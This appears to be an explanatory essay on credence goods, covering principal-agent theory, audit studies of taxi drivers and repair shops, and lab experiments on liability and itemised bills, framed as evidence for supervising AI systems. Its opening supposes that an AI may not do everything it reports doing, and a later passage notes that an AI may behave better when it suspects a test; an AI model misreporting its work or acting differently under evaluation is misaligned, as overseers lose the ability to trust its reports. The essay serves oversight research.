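# Overseeing experts whose work you cannot judge: the economic evidence and its use for supervising AI

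## Why some expert work cannot be judged by the person who pays for it

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one she needed. Car repair is the usual example, and *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the case of a leaking radiator. A new gasket sometimes stops the leak for good, but sometimes the leak returns after a few days and the radiator has to be replaced. Only the mechanic can find out which repair the car needs, so the owner relies on his word when she decides what to pay for.

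That leaves the mechanic several ways to cheat her. If the car needs a new cooler and he changes only the gasket, theKEEP problem remains, which economists call undertreatment. If he fits a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, that is overtreatment, a more expensive repair than the problem needs. If he correctly changes the gasket but bills her for a new cooler, he is overcharging, or charging for more than he provided. Undertreatment and overtreatment both waste parts and labour. Overcharging at first only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that it also becomes wasteful when people fear it enough to put off repairs, visit several garages for opinions or stay away altogether.

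People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are often in the owner's position. They can see that a program runs or that a report reads well, but cannot tell whether the work was right for the task or whether the system did everything it reported doing. For half a century, economists have studied what a buyer in that position can do, and they have tested much of it in experiments.

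### Principals, agents and results that nobody can read

The garage is one case of a general relationship, which Ross (1973) defined for economists. One party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some range of decisions. An employee is the agent of an employer, and a lawyer is the agent of a client. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, traced the trouble in such relationships to two difficulties. The parties want different things, and the principal measures the agent's performance imperfectly. Either difficulty alone would be manageable. A mechanic who wanted exactly what the owner wants would need no checking, and an owner who could verify that the mechanic had made the right choice could pay him a fixed fee for making it.

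The principal may be unable to see the agent's effort or the agent's knowledge, and what she can do about it depends on which is hidden. Effort is hidden when the owner does not know whether the mechanic spent an hour tracing the leak or glanced under the bonnet. Information is hidden when he knows that a gasket would be enough and she does not. A camera over the workbench would largely solve the first problem but do almost nothing for the second, since she could watch the whole repair and still not know whether the old cooler needed replacing.

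The textbook remedy for hidden effort is to pay by results. But results depend partly on luck, and an agent who bears that risk will want compensation for it, so the principal has to balance incentives against risk. Holmström's rule is that the contract should tie pay to everything that is informative about what the agent chose to do, and to nothing else. This is easy when sales rise with a salesman's effort. It is much harder with a surgeon, the example in VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, because nobody can watch everything she does, and tying her pay to outcomes brings problems of its own, since patients can do badly after faultless surgery.

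With credence goods, the outcome may reveal nothing about whether the expert served the customer properly. Emons (1997) observed in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work just as well when there was nothing wrong with the old ones. Likewise, a patient can be perfectly well after losing a healthy appendix. Nor does a bad outcome prove neglect, since a wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. If the owner of the leaking car refuses to pay unless it runs, the mechanic has a reason not to undertreat her. But the car also runs if the mechanic installs a needless new cooler, or replaces a gasket and bills her for a cooler, so her condition leaves both practices as profitable as before.

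### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everybody knows what it is and where to get it. Clothes are search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before buying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Phillip Nelson proposed this classification in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, typically repair services.

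Repeat purchases teach the buyer of a credence good much less than they teach the buyer of an experience good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that a buyer of an experience good always values more quality and knows which quality she prefers at given prices. A wine drinker who has tried two bottles can choose between them next time. A car owner, however, gains nothing from quality beyond what is sufficient. If her car needs only a new gasket, a new cooler is of no more use to her. Even if she knows the price of both repairs, she does not know which one she would want.

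Darby and Karni's problem also differs from the better-known one George Akerlof had described three years earlier, in which a seller hides a defect in what he sells. In their problem, the cooler may work perfectly well. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, return to the 1973 paper and name two ingredients of the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what service she needs, and it is cheaper to get the diagnosis and the service from the same supplier. They call this bundling crucial. It means that the person who tells the owner what is wrong with her car also earns money from fixing it.

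### What the car needed and what the mechanic did

The owner does not know what the car needed, and she may also not know what the mechanic did to it. People often treat these two gaps in her knowledge as one.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic who replaces a part to put the old one in the trunk of the car. The old part is good evidence that he took it out, so he can hardly charge for a replacement he never made. But it doesn't show that the part needed replacing, unless the owner can examine it and recognise the fault. The same is true of the step-by-step photographs that some restorers of historic cars take of their work for customers.

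The customer's not knowing what she needs is the more basic of the two gaps. An owner who could diagnose the leak herself would ask for a gasket when that was enough and refuse to pay for a cooler. Dulleck and Kerschbamer remark that such a customer might face no credence goods problem. The same operation can therefore be a credence good for most patients but closer to an ordinary purchase for a patient who is a doctor.

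The term "credence good" has caused confusion because a second line of research uses it for goods whose buyers know exactly what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, or what benefit came of it. Examples are organic food, tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins, and electricity from low-emission plants. Dulleck and colleagues keep to the first meaning, in which the buyer does not know what she needs but does notice whether her problem has gone away. Most of the research on experts builds on that meaning.

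With a large or a small problem, and a large or a small repair, there are four possible combinations, and the buyer is satisfied in three of them. Only when she has the large problem and gets the small repair does she find out that something went wrong. In that one case she learns everything, both what she needed and what she got. (This assumes that the right repair always works. Emons's aching tooth is a reminder that in medicine it often does not, and some of the theoretical models treat success as a matter of chance for that reason.)

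### Dishonest experts and mistaken ones

A mechanic who fits an unnecessary cooler may be lying, may have misread the leak, or may not have bothered to look properly. The owner can't tell which, because in all three cases the car runs and the bill is high.

The economics of credence goods is mostly about experts who lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave out differences in ability between experts, and effort in diagnosis that the customer cannot observe, because these problems seem less specific to credence goods, though they do not regard them as less important. In their model, an expert who examines a customer learns the truth, so any wrong treatment is deliberate. The model is therefore useful for studying incentives but of little use for studying incompetence. If a mechanic sincerely but wrongly believes that the cooler is finished, a payment scheme that makes lying unprofitable will not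 correct the mistake. Better training, in turn, will not stop a mechanic who knows that the cooler still works and lies about it.

When real experts provide unnecessary services, it is often hard to tell fraud from ignorance. In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues, professional car mechanics provided unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants did. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer suggest that the mechanics may have been following rules of thumb from their professional training. If so, some unnecessary services result from habit rather than fraud or ignorance, and removing the profit might not stop them.

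### The standard model in numbers

In a 2006 article, Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a small model of the garage case that brought together most of the earlier theory. Dulleck and colleagues then simplified the model for the laboratory, and the numbers used here come from their version.

A buyer has either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to her. The expert has a cheap treatment, which costs him 2 and solves only the small problem, and an expensive one, which costs him 6 and solves either. He posts a price for each, and the buyer then decides whether to deal with him. If she declines, each of them gets 1.6. If she agrees, she cannot back out. The expert learns at no cost which problem she has, chooses a treatment, and then chooses which of the two prices to charge. The buyer gets 10 minus the price if the treatment solves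 her problem and loses the price if it does not. The expert gets the price he charged minus the cost of the treatment he actually provided.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that both sides know all these numbers, including the expert's costs. They call this a very strong assumption, and few car owners know what a cooler costs their garage.

Suppose the expert asks 4 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the dear one, and that nothing prevents him from cheating.

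| Buyer's problem | Treatment | Price charged | Buyer gets | Expert gets | Together | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cheap | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Honest service |
| Small | Cheap | 9 | 1 | 7 | 8 | Overcharging |
| Small | Dear | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Overtreatment |
| Large | Dear | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Honest service |
| Large | Cheap | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | Undertreatment |
| Large | Cheap | 9 | −9 | 7 | −2 | Undertreatment and overcharging |

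(He could also provide the dear treatment and charge 4 for it, but he would lose 2 each time.)

In three of the six rows, the buyer pays 9, her problem is fixed, and she ends up with exactly 1. She cannot tell whether she got an honest repair of a large problem, an unnecessarily large repair of a small one, or a false bill. If she could see which treatment the expert provided, she could rule out the false bill, but she still could not tell the other two apart. Only many visits would give her a hint, because about half of her bills should be for 4.

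The expert's column shows that when the problem is small, he earns 2 by being honest, 3 by overtreating and 7 by overcharging. If he can bill for work he hasn't done, he therefore has no reason to do unnecessary work. Overtreatment becomes attractive only when the buyer can check what he did. At these prices, he also has no reason to undertreat and bill honestly, because the cheap treatment earns him 2 and the expensive one earns him 3. But if he charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, he would earn 4 and 2 respectively, and would gain by giving everyone the cheap treatment.

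The column for the two together shows which kinds of cheating waste value and which only transfer it. Overcharging moves 5 from the buyer to the expert and leaves the total at 8. Overtreatment wastes 4, the difference in cost between the treatments. Undertreatment is the worst of the three. An expert who gives every buyer the cheap treatment produces an average total of 3, whatever he charges, which is less than the 3.2 the pair would have had if they had not traded.

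At prices of 4 and 9, honest service gives the buyer 3.5 on average and the expert 2.5, more than the 1.6 each gets if they don't trade. But an expert who cares only about money and faces no constraints will always provide the cheap treatment and charge 9. He then earns 7, and the buyer loses 4 on average. A buyer who expects this will stay away, so the expert's freedom to cheat leaves him worse off too. He therefore has his own reason to accept a guarantee or an itemised bill, either of which should in theory be enough to bring the buyer back.

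## Finding out how often experts cheat

In the standard model, an expert who cares only about money and faces no constraints cheats every customer. It is hard to find out how often real experts cheat, because a customer who has paid for a cooler the car didn't need drives away satisfied and doesn't complain. Records of what experts sold do not settle the matter either. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may take advantage of patients who know less, or doctors and their families may be healthier or more wary of surgery. Nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing which operations the patients needed.

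### How an audit study works

In an audit study, undercover customers bring experts a problem whose correct solution the researchers already know. The researchers either planted the fault themselves or, for a taxi ride, can work out the proper route and fare. The experts cannot tell these customers from any others who are unable to judge the work.

*Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) tested German computer repair shops with twelve identical refurbished laptops. The researchers bought the laptops in perfect working order and slid the memory modules slightly out of their slots, as can happen when someone drops a laptop. A laptop with loose modules beeps and shows a black screen. A repairer who opens it sees the problem immediately and only has to push the modules back in. This repair needs no spare parts, and any other repair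 on the bill was either unnecessary or never done.

The researchers then wrote a script, so that every shop heard the same story from the same sort of customer. In the first email, the customer wrote that he had dropped his laptop and it no longer started, and asked whether he could bring it in. The second email differed between shops in one feature, such as whether the customer guessed what was wrong, and the researchers assigned the versions at random. The people who carried the laptops into the shops knew neither the research question nor the contents of the second email, so their manner could not influence the result. The researchers then collected the laptops and compared the bills.

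Audits only work with simple problems, because if competent repairers could honestly disagree about a fault, a wrong repair would be weak evidence of cheating. Kerschbamer and colleagues chose a fault that is hard to miss and later described it to 30 repair shops, 28 of which called it easy or very easy to diagnose. Audits therefore reveal little about obscure problems, where customers depend on experts most and a dishonest expert probably has the most room to cheat.

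Fraud is difficult to tell from incompetence when a fault is harder to diagnose. In an earlier German test with a less obvious computer fault, only 75% of the repairs succeeded, compared with 98% for the loose memory modules. Henry Schneider, who took a car with planted defects to garages, acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence as one reason for the bad repairs he got. A mechanic may also replace a part early out of excessive caution. Varying the script helps because incompetent and overcautious repairers will turn up in every group. They can raise the overall rate of wrong repairs, but they cannot explain why one script leads to higher bills than another, unless the script itself misleads honest repairers.

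An expert who suspects a test may also behave better than usual, which would make the measured rate of cheating too low. People who plant test cases for AI systems have the same worry. Researchers usually try to avoid suspicion by making the visit look ordinary. Of the 30 shops in the German survey, 17 said that customers often or very often arrive with a rough diagnosis, so a customer who offered one was unlikely to stand out.

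### Customers who seem not to know

Taxi rides are particularly well suited to an audit because almost any driver can find the way, the passenger nearly always arrives, and a detour benefits only the driver. A passenger who does not know the city cannot tell whether the driver took a detour, which is a form of overtreatment. One who does not know the tariff cannot tell whether the fare was inflated, which is overcharging.

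Balafoutas and colleagues sent passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens, covering 16 routes and a total of 4,400 kilometres. The passengers travelled in threes, taking separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination at almost the same time, so that traffic and roadworks affected all three alike. The first passenger named the destination in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he was not familiar with the city. The third said the same thing in English. Since one tariff applies all over Greece, a driver would expect the Greek stranger to know it about as well as a local would, but could expect the foreigner to know neither the streets nor the tariff. Each passenger carried a hidden GPS logger that recorded the route, which the researchers used to calculate the correct fare for the route taken.

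The drivers had good reason to cheat. They either owned their taxis or leased them for a fixed sum of roughly 35 euros a shift, so they kept whatever they added to a fare. Balafoutas and colleagues estimated that a minute of detour at 40 kilometres an hour earned a driver about 37 cents after fuel, compared with 16 cents for a minute in a traffic jam. Drivers were also very unlikely to meet the same passenger again in a city with 14,000 taxis.

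About 45% of the drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged, according to the summary by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. In an early version of the study, based on 174 rides, detours were twice as long for passengers who had said they did not know the city. In the full sample, Greeks who did not know the city and foreigners suffered equally from detours. But drivers overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek speakers on only 6%, as Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) report in *The Economics of Credence Goods – a Survey of Recent Lab and Field Experiments*. Overcharging also cost passengers more. When it happened, it added about 3 euros, or roughly a quarter, to the fare, while detours cost less than 1 euro on average.

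The researchers measured detours against the shortest of the three rides, so they would have missed part of the detour if all three drivers went the long way round. But the 45% figure also includes drivers who strayed only a little, some of whom may have just chosen a slightly worse road. Neither problem affects the comparison between passengers, which is more informative. Drivers took longer routes with passengers who did not know the streets and overcharged those who did not know the tariff. Kerschbamer and Sutter concede that some drivers may have overcharged foreigners for being foreign rather than for seeming uninformed, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives. But dislike of foreigners would not explain the longer detours for Greeks from out of town.

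Looking rich mattered less. In the early version, half the passengers wore suits and carried briefcases, and they seemed to fare worse than those with casual clothes and backpacks. The article published under the same title (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) had twice as many rides and reported no effect of perceived income. In another audit, Swiss dentists recommended needless treatment more often when the patient appeared to be of lower social status.

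Most drivers did not cheat on the fare. Even among foreigners, who were easy to cheat, 77% paid the correct price for the distance driven. The model's prediction that a selfish expert always cheats therefore fits a minority of these drivers, and how many it fits depended on how uninformed the passenger seemed.

Kerschbamer and Sutter advise taxi passengers to look informed, for example by telling the driver which main streets to take. With a map on her phone, a passenger can know the route about as well as the driver does. A person with a broken laptop can also look up the fault, but what she finds is less reliable. For the beeps in the German experiment, a web page listed the memory modules as the first possible cause and the main board, a much more expensive part, as the second. Kerschbamer and colleagues gave some shops the correct guess and others the wrong one. Two other groups of shops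 heard no guess but were given a price limit, above which they had to contact the owner before going ahead. Each limit was roughly what the repair would cost if one of the two guesses were true.

| What the second email added | Shops that did the work | Average bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | €38 |
| A correct guess (memory modules) | 24 | €45 |
| A price limit of €50 | 23 | €47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | 22 | €84.50 |
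| A price limit of €200 | 24 | €87 |

Customers who offered the correct guess paid slightly more on average than those who offered none, though the difference may be due to chance. Kerschbamer and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect a modest saving, but they saw no sign of one. Savings were possible, since about 40% of the shops that heard no guess charged more than the usual diagnosis fee, which should have covered the whole job. But the guess, "a problem with the memory modules", was vague enough that a dishonest shop could agree with it and still replace a module that only needed pushing back into place.

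The wrong guess roughly doubled the average price, partly because of one bill of 450 euros. Without that bill, the average falls to 67 euros, still about 76% more than the customer paid when she said nothing. The increase probably didn't come from honest repairers looking in the wrong place, because 26 of the 30 shops in the survey said that a wrong guess would not, or would probably not, make the job take longer. The shops also billed for unrelated work more often when the customer had given the wrong guess or the high price limit (10 of 46 jobs, compared with 5 of the other 71), and they charged more for it. Shops with bad online ratings raised their prices the most.

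One reading is that a customer who blames the main board has revealed that she expects a large bill and would not recognise a small fault. The price limits fit this reading. A limit of 200 euros raised the average bill as much as the wrong guess did, although it contained no information about the fault. The shops did not simply charge as much as she seemed willing to pay, since their average bill stayed far below 200 euros. Nor did a low limit protect her, because about a third of the shops that heard the 50-euro limit charged more than that. (The researchers always agreed when a shop called to ask, which a real owner might not do.)

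An owner who reads the web page cannot tell which of the two guesses is right. If she tells the shop whichever she prefers, she gains nothing when she is right and pays much more when she is wrong, so she would do better to keep quiet. More precise knowledge seems to help. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an experiment by Hall and colleagues (2019) in which prices were about 40% higher for customers who said they had no idea what was wrong than for customers who asked the shop to change the specific part that caused the problem. A customer who can name the exact repair is buying an ordinary good and does not need the shop's diagnosis, whereas a customer with only a theory still depends on the shop to say whether it is true.

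### Payers who are not there

Insured people tend to have higher medical bills than uninsured people, and Kerschbamer and Sutter list four possible reasons. People who expect to be ill may be more likely to buy insurance. Insured patients may ask for more care because it costs them little. Doctors who care about their patients' expenses may prescribe more when the patient will not have to pay. Or doctors may prescribe more because they profit from it and expect nobody to object.

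Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care over costs that someone else will bear. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter coined the term second-degree moral hazard for cases where a seller expects this carelessness from a customer and takes advantage of it. An audit is a good way to test for this. The undercover customers behave the same way whoever is supposed to pay, so if the bill is higher when someone else is supposedly paying, the seller must have raised it.

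*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) describes a version of the test run in Athens taxis. Two men and two women each took a taxi from the same place to the same destination, one or two minutes apart. All four told the driver that they were not from Athens and, once the ride had begun, asked whether they could have a receipt at the end. One man and one woman added that they needed it because their employer would reimburse them. Asking for a receipt should have made no difference in itself, since every taxi had to be able to print one.

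After that sentence, the share of passengers who paid too much rose by about 17 percentage points in the full sample of 400 rides, and by about 13 points in the earlier version, which had 256 rides. Detours did not change. This makes sense if drivers consider whether the passenger will object. A detour wastes the passenger's time whoever pays, but an inflated fare costs only the employer when the passenger is reimbursed.

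In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) found a larger effect in computer repairs in Austria. They tampered with one of the two memory modules in each of a set of identical computers, so that the computers would not start and displayed an unambiguous error message. Helpers posing as customers took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of the country's computer repair shops. At the end of the conversation, each helper said he needed either a bill or a bill for his insurance. Three shops claimed that the computer was beyond repair. At the others, the average bill was about 70 euros for customers who did not mention insurance and 129 euros for those who did, an increase of more than 80%.

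The bill alone would not have shown where the extra money went, so the researchers had their university's IT department check what the shop had really done to each computer, and compared the result with the bill. Needless parts accounted for about a third of the increase. Shops fitted them only when the customer had mentioned insurance, which quickly pushed the bill above 200 euros. The other two thirds, about 40 euros, came from working time. Shops charged insured customers for about half an hour more on average, although the repair takes only 10 to 15 minutes. Most shops bill by the half hour, so some rounding up is normal, but Kerschbamer and Sutter think it unlikely that mechanics spent an extra half hour looking for other faults only when an insurer was paying.

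The researchers had to infer this overcharging because they did not watch anyone at work. A needless part can be found inside the machine, but hours that nobody worked appear only on the bill, which may be one reason why most of the padding consisted of such hours. When asked why insured customers received higher bills, repair shops mostly answered that these customers are less concerned about keeping costs down.

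A doctor or mechanic might also be more generous with an insured customer for her own good. An experiment by Lu (2014), which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, makes this seem unlikely for doctors. Lu randomly varied whether doctors heard that a patient was insured or uninsured, and whether they heard that the patient would buy the prescribed drugs from them or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the money wrote prescriptions that were 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share treated both alike. If doctors had prescribed expensive drugs because insured patients could afford them, they should have done so whether or not they expected a share.

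### Cheating, mistakes and bad advice

Germany's largest automobile club, the ADAC, has run undercover tests of garages for many years and publishes the results for its members. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used the club's tests from 2006 and from 2008 to 2010 to study which garages cheat. Club members lent cars due for their main inspection, and experts gave each car the same five faults: a broken number-plate lamp, a spare tyre low on air, a loose exhaust, too little coolant and a headlight pointed too far down. Every car maker's inspection guidelines include these items, so a garage that followed them should have found all five faults. The club counted a garage as overcharging if it billed for more repairs than it had carried out.

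Only 6 of the 134 German garages in the sample, or 4.5%, billed for repairs they had not made. Rasch and Waibel regard this as a lower limit because it leaves out garages that charged for a more expensive version of a repair they did carry out. The US Department of Transportation once estimated that about half of all American car repairs are unnecessary, but that figure measures overtreatment rather than billing for work not done.

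Three of the six garages had debts larger than their assets, compared with about 12% of the other garages. Only one of the six had an above-average number of competitors within ten kilometres, while about half of the others did. Three were close to a motorway, where many customers are passing through and will not return, compared with 27% of the others, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in so small a group. Rasch and Waibel suggest that a garage near bankruptcy has less future business to lose, and that a customer with many garages nearby can more easily check a diagnosis elsewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but with only six cases, one or two different garages could have changed these comparisons.

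The overcharging garages also found fewer of the planted faults, 3.0 out of five on average compared with 4.3 for the rest. Rasch and Waibel's explanation is that a competent garage has lower costs, so it profits more from a customer who accepts an honest offer and has more to lose if she goes elsewhere. But a careless garage might also overlook a fault, tick it off on the checklist and bill for it without intending to deceive. They cannot distinguish deliberate false bills from accidental ones in their data, and they assume that garages knew what they were charging for. The laptop and taxi experiments are stronger evidence of intent, because prices and routes changed when only what the customer said differed.

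The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in medicine. Das and colleagues (2016) studied primary care in India using standardised patients, people trained to present the same complaint to one practitioner after another. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite their work as evidence that higher prices go together with more extensive care. Practitioners may provide unnecessary care when it pays well, or the more thorough ones may charge more. The correlation alone does not show which is true.

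Some of the worst results come from financial advice. Anagol and colleagues (2017) sent auditors to life-insurance agents in India, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the agents recommended a suitable product as rarely as 5% of the time. They commonly recommended products that earned them higher commissions. The gap between these results and the German garages' 4.5% partly reflects differences between trades and countries, but the two kinds of misconduct also carry different risks. A garage that bills for a lamp it never replaced has made a false written claim that anyone can disprove by looking at the lamp. An agent who recommends the wrong policy has only given an opinion, and the customer would need much of the agent's knowledge to show that it was bad.

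## Requiring a guaranteed result or an itemised bill

A car owner who distrusts her mechanic can ask him, before the repair, to guarantee that the car will work or to give her an itemised bill that she can check. Economists study strict versions of both, which they call liability and verifiability. Liability means that the expert must provide a treatment that solves the problem, so he cannot undertreat. Verifiability means that the buyer can see which treatment he provided, so he cannot charge for a new cooler when he only changed a gasket.

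A guarantee does not rule out needless repairs or false bills, and an accurate bill may be for the wrong repair. In the standard model, however, either rule alone is enough, because competition pushes experts towards prices that make cheating unprofitable.

### How prices are supposed to keep experts honest

As before, a solution is worth 10 to the buyer, the two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, and a buyer who stays away gets 1.6. Suppose that four experts who care only about money compete for four buyers, that an expert without customers earns nothing, and that prices are whole numbers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) first work out what should happen under each rule, then run this market with language models as both experts and buyers.

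With no rule, an expert earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher of his two prices. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment solves half of their problems, which is worth 5 on average, so a buyer gets 5 minus the higher price. This is more than 1.6 only if the price is 3 or less. The treatment costs the expert 2, and he has to charge at least 3 to earn anything. The price is therefore 3, buyers net 2 on average, and every large problem remains unsolved.

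With verifiability, the expert has to charge the price that belongs to the treatment he provides. What matters now is the mark-up, which is the price minus his cost. He will provide whichever treatment has the larger mark-up, and a buyer who knows his costs can work out from the posted prices which one that will be. These are examples of the lowest prices an expert could post under each strategy and still earn something:

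| Price of cheap / dear treatment | Expert earns on cheap / dear | What he provides | Buyer nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 | Always the cheap one | 2 |
| 2 / 7 | 0 / 1 | Always the dear one | 3 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | The one she needs | 5 |

Prices of 3 and 7 are equal mark-up prices. The expert earns 1 on either treatment, so he gains nothing by lying, and the model assumes that he then tells the truth. The buyer pays 5 on average and is sure to have her problem solved. No other prices give her as good a deal and still leave the expert a profit, so an expert who posts different prices loses his customers.

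With liability, the expert has to provide the expensive treatment when the problem is large. When the problem is small, he provides the cheap treatment but charges the higher price anyway, because the buyer cannot see what he did. Buyers therefore ignore the lower price, since no expert will charge it. The expert's average cost is 4, halfway between the two treatments' costs of 2 and 6, and competition brings the price down to 5. The buyer again nets 5. In effect, both treatments have the same price, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call a uniform price. A mechanic who charges it would lose money by fitting a needless cooler, and he cannot bill for anything more expensive.

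The owner can recognise equal mark-ups only if she knows what each repair costs the garage. Under liability, she only needs to compare the highest prices garages post, but somebody must be able to establish afterwards whether the car was fixed.

Both solutions also assume that all buyers have the same chance of a large problem and value a solution equally, and that diagnosis is free and always correct. Buyers must accept whatever the expert recommends at his posted price, and the expert must do the work even at a loss. At a uniform price of 5, he loses 1 on every large problem and earns 3 on every small one, so a garage that could turn away cars with large problems would do so.

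The results change if buyers can walk away after hearing the recommendation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe models by Fong and colleagues in which a single expert faces such buyers. With verifiability, he may profit most by giving everyone the expensive treatment, or everyone the cheap one, depending on which problem is more common and more valuable to solve. Liability still works perfectly as long as the expected value of a solution exceeds the cost of the expensive treatment, as it does here (10 against 6). Otherwise, buyers have to refuse some expensive treatments to keep the expert honest, and some large problems go unsolved.

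### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the model on 936 students, who played for money and earned about 14 euros each. They switched four features of the market on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between experts, and whether buyers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before. This gave 16 conditions. In each, groups of four buyers and four experts traded for 16 rounds, and experts set their own prices. After every round a buyer saw what she had earned, so she knew whether the treatment had worked.

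In the baseline, the computer paired each buyer with a random expert in every round. Since the expert had no competitors, he should have kept nearly all the gains, by posting prices of 6 and 10 under verifiability or a top price of 8 under liability. With no rule, nobody should have traded. Buyers would pay at most 3, which would leave the expert with 1, less than the 1.6 he received for not trading.

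| Baseline result | No rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Large problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Small problems overtreated | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Buyer's average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

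Efficiency here is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and experts achieved. Liability raised it to more than four times the level without a rule. Verifiability did not significantly change trade, undertreatment or efficiency, although the theory predicts that it works as well as liability. Without liability, buyers earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading, and they were slow to learn this. They traded in the next round 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and 32% of the time after one that failed. A buyer with a small problem could not be undertreated, so she might keep trusting an expert who cheated every buyer with a large one.

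Under liability, experts overcharged in three quarters of the cases where they could. This cost buyers little, because experts most often posted prices of 6 and 8, so a false bill added only 2 points. The guarantee also raised the average price buyers paid, from 7.08 with no rule to 7.77 with liability.

The small gap between prices also limits what we can learn from the experiment about itemised bills, because verifiability prevents overcharging, which did little damage here. In the Austrian computer repairs, about two thirds of the extra charge to insured customers was for working time that the repair did not need. A bill that customers could check would have been more useful there, unless the shops had responded by fitting more needless parts.

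Choosing between experts made treatments cheaper but not more reliable. This table gives efficiency in all 16 conditions:

| Rule | Baseline | Recognisable experts | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Competition lowered prices by about 2 points and brought in many more buyers. With no rule, the share of buyers who traded rose from 45% to 73%, but experts also undertreated more of the large problems, 73% compared with 53%. That increase may be due to chance, but undertreatment did not fall. Low prices attracted buyers to treatments that often did not work, so the additional trade produced no additional value.

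Under liability, competition moved nearly all the gains to the buyers, who earned 4.56 on average. Experts earned 1.23, less than they would have earned by not trading. Real garages could not keep trading on those terms for long.

Verifiability worked best when buyers could both choose their expert and recognise him. Undertreatment then fell to 36%. But experts overtreated 19% of small problems, up from 5%, and efficiency was still less than half its level under liability in the same kind of market.

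### Why the itemised bill did not help

Experts almost never posted the equal mark-ups that were supposed to keep them honest. In the baseline with verifiability, they did so in only about 4% of cases, and in about 95% the cheap treatment was more profitable. The most common prices were again 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. At these prices, an honest expert and his buyer would each earn 4 from a small problem and 2 from a large one, which looks fair. But when the problem was large, the expert could earn 4 instead of 2 by providing the cheap treatment, and experts did this most of the time.

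Experts rarely posted equal mark-ups, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because when they did, they still overtreated about 40% of small problems, although they gained nothing by it. To find out why, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017) ran the market again with 128 new participants and let the computer set the prices (*How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*). The expensive treatment always cost the buyer 8, and the price of the cheap one varied. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment, except in the top row, which only one version included.

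| Price of cheap treatment | Expert earns on cheap / dear | Large problems undertreated | Small problems overtreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 / 2 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 / 2 | 10–24% | 33–53% |
| 5 | 3 / 2 | 74–78% | 0–10% |
| 6 | 4 / 2 | 77–88% | 0–8% |
| 7 | 5 / 2 | 64–82% | 0% |

Mark-ups clearly influenced the experts. When the mark-up on the cheap treatment was just 1 higher than on the expensive one, experts undertreated about three quarters of the large problems. When the mark-ups were equal (the row for a price of 4), they undertreated far less often, but a third to a half of the buyers with small problems still got the expensive treatment.

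The likely reason is that an expert can compare his earnings with the buyer's. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest expert who treats a small problem earns 2 while the buyer earns 6. If he provides the expensive treatment, they both earn 2. An expert who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore remove the difference without reducing his own earnings.

Kerschbamer and colleagues could classify 53 of the 64 experts by their choices. Thirteen gave buyers the right treatment even when the wrong one paid better. Ten chose whatever made the earnings more equal, even at some cost to themselves. Only 13 behaved as the standard model assumes, choosing the treatment that paid them more and giving the buyer the right one when both paid the same. The remaining 17 also chose the treatment that paid them more, but did not reliably give the buyer the right one when the pay was equal.

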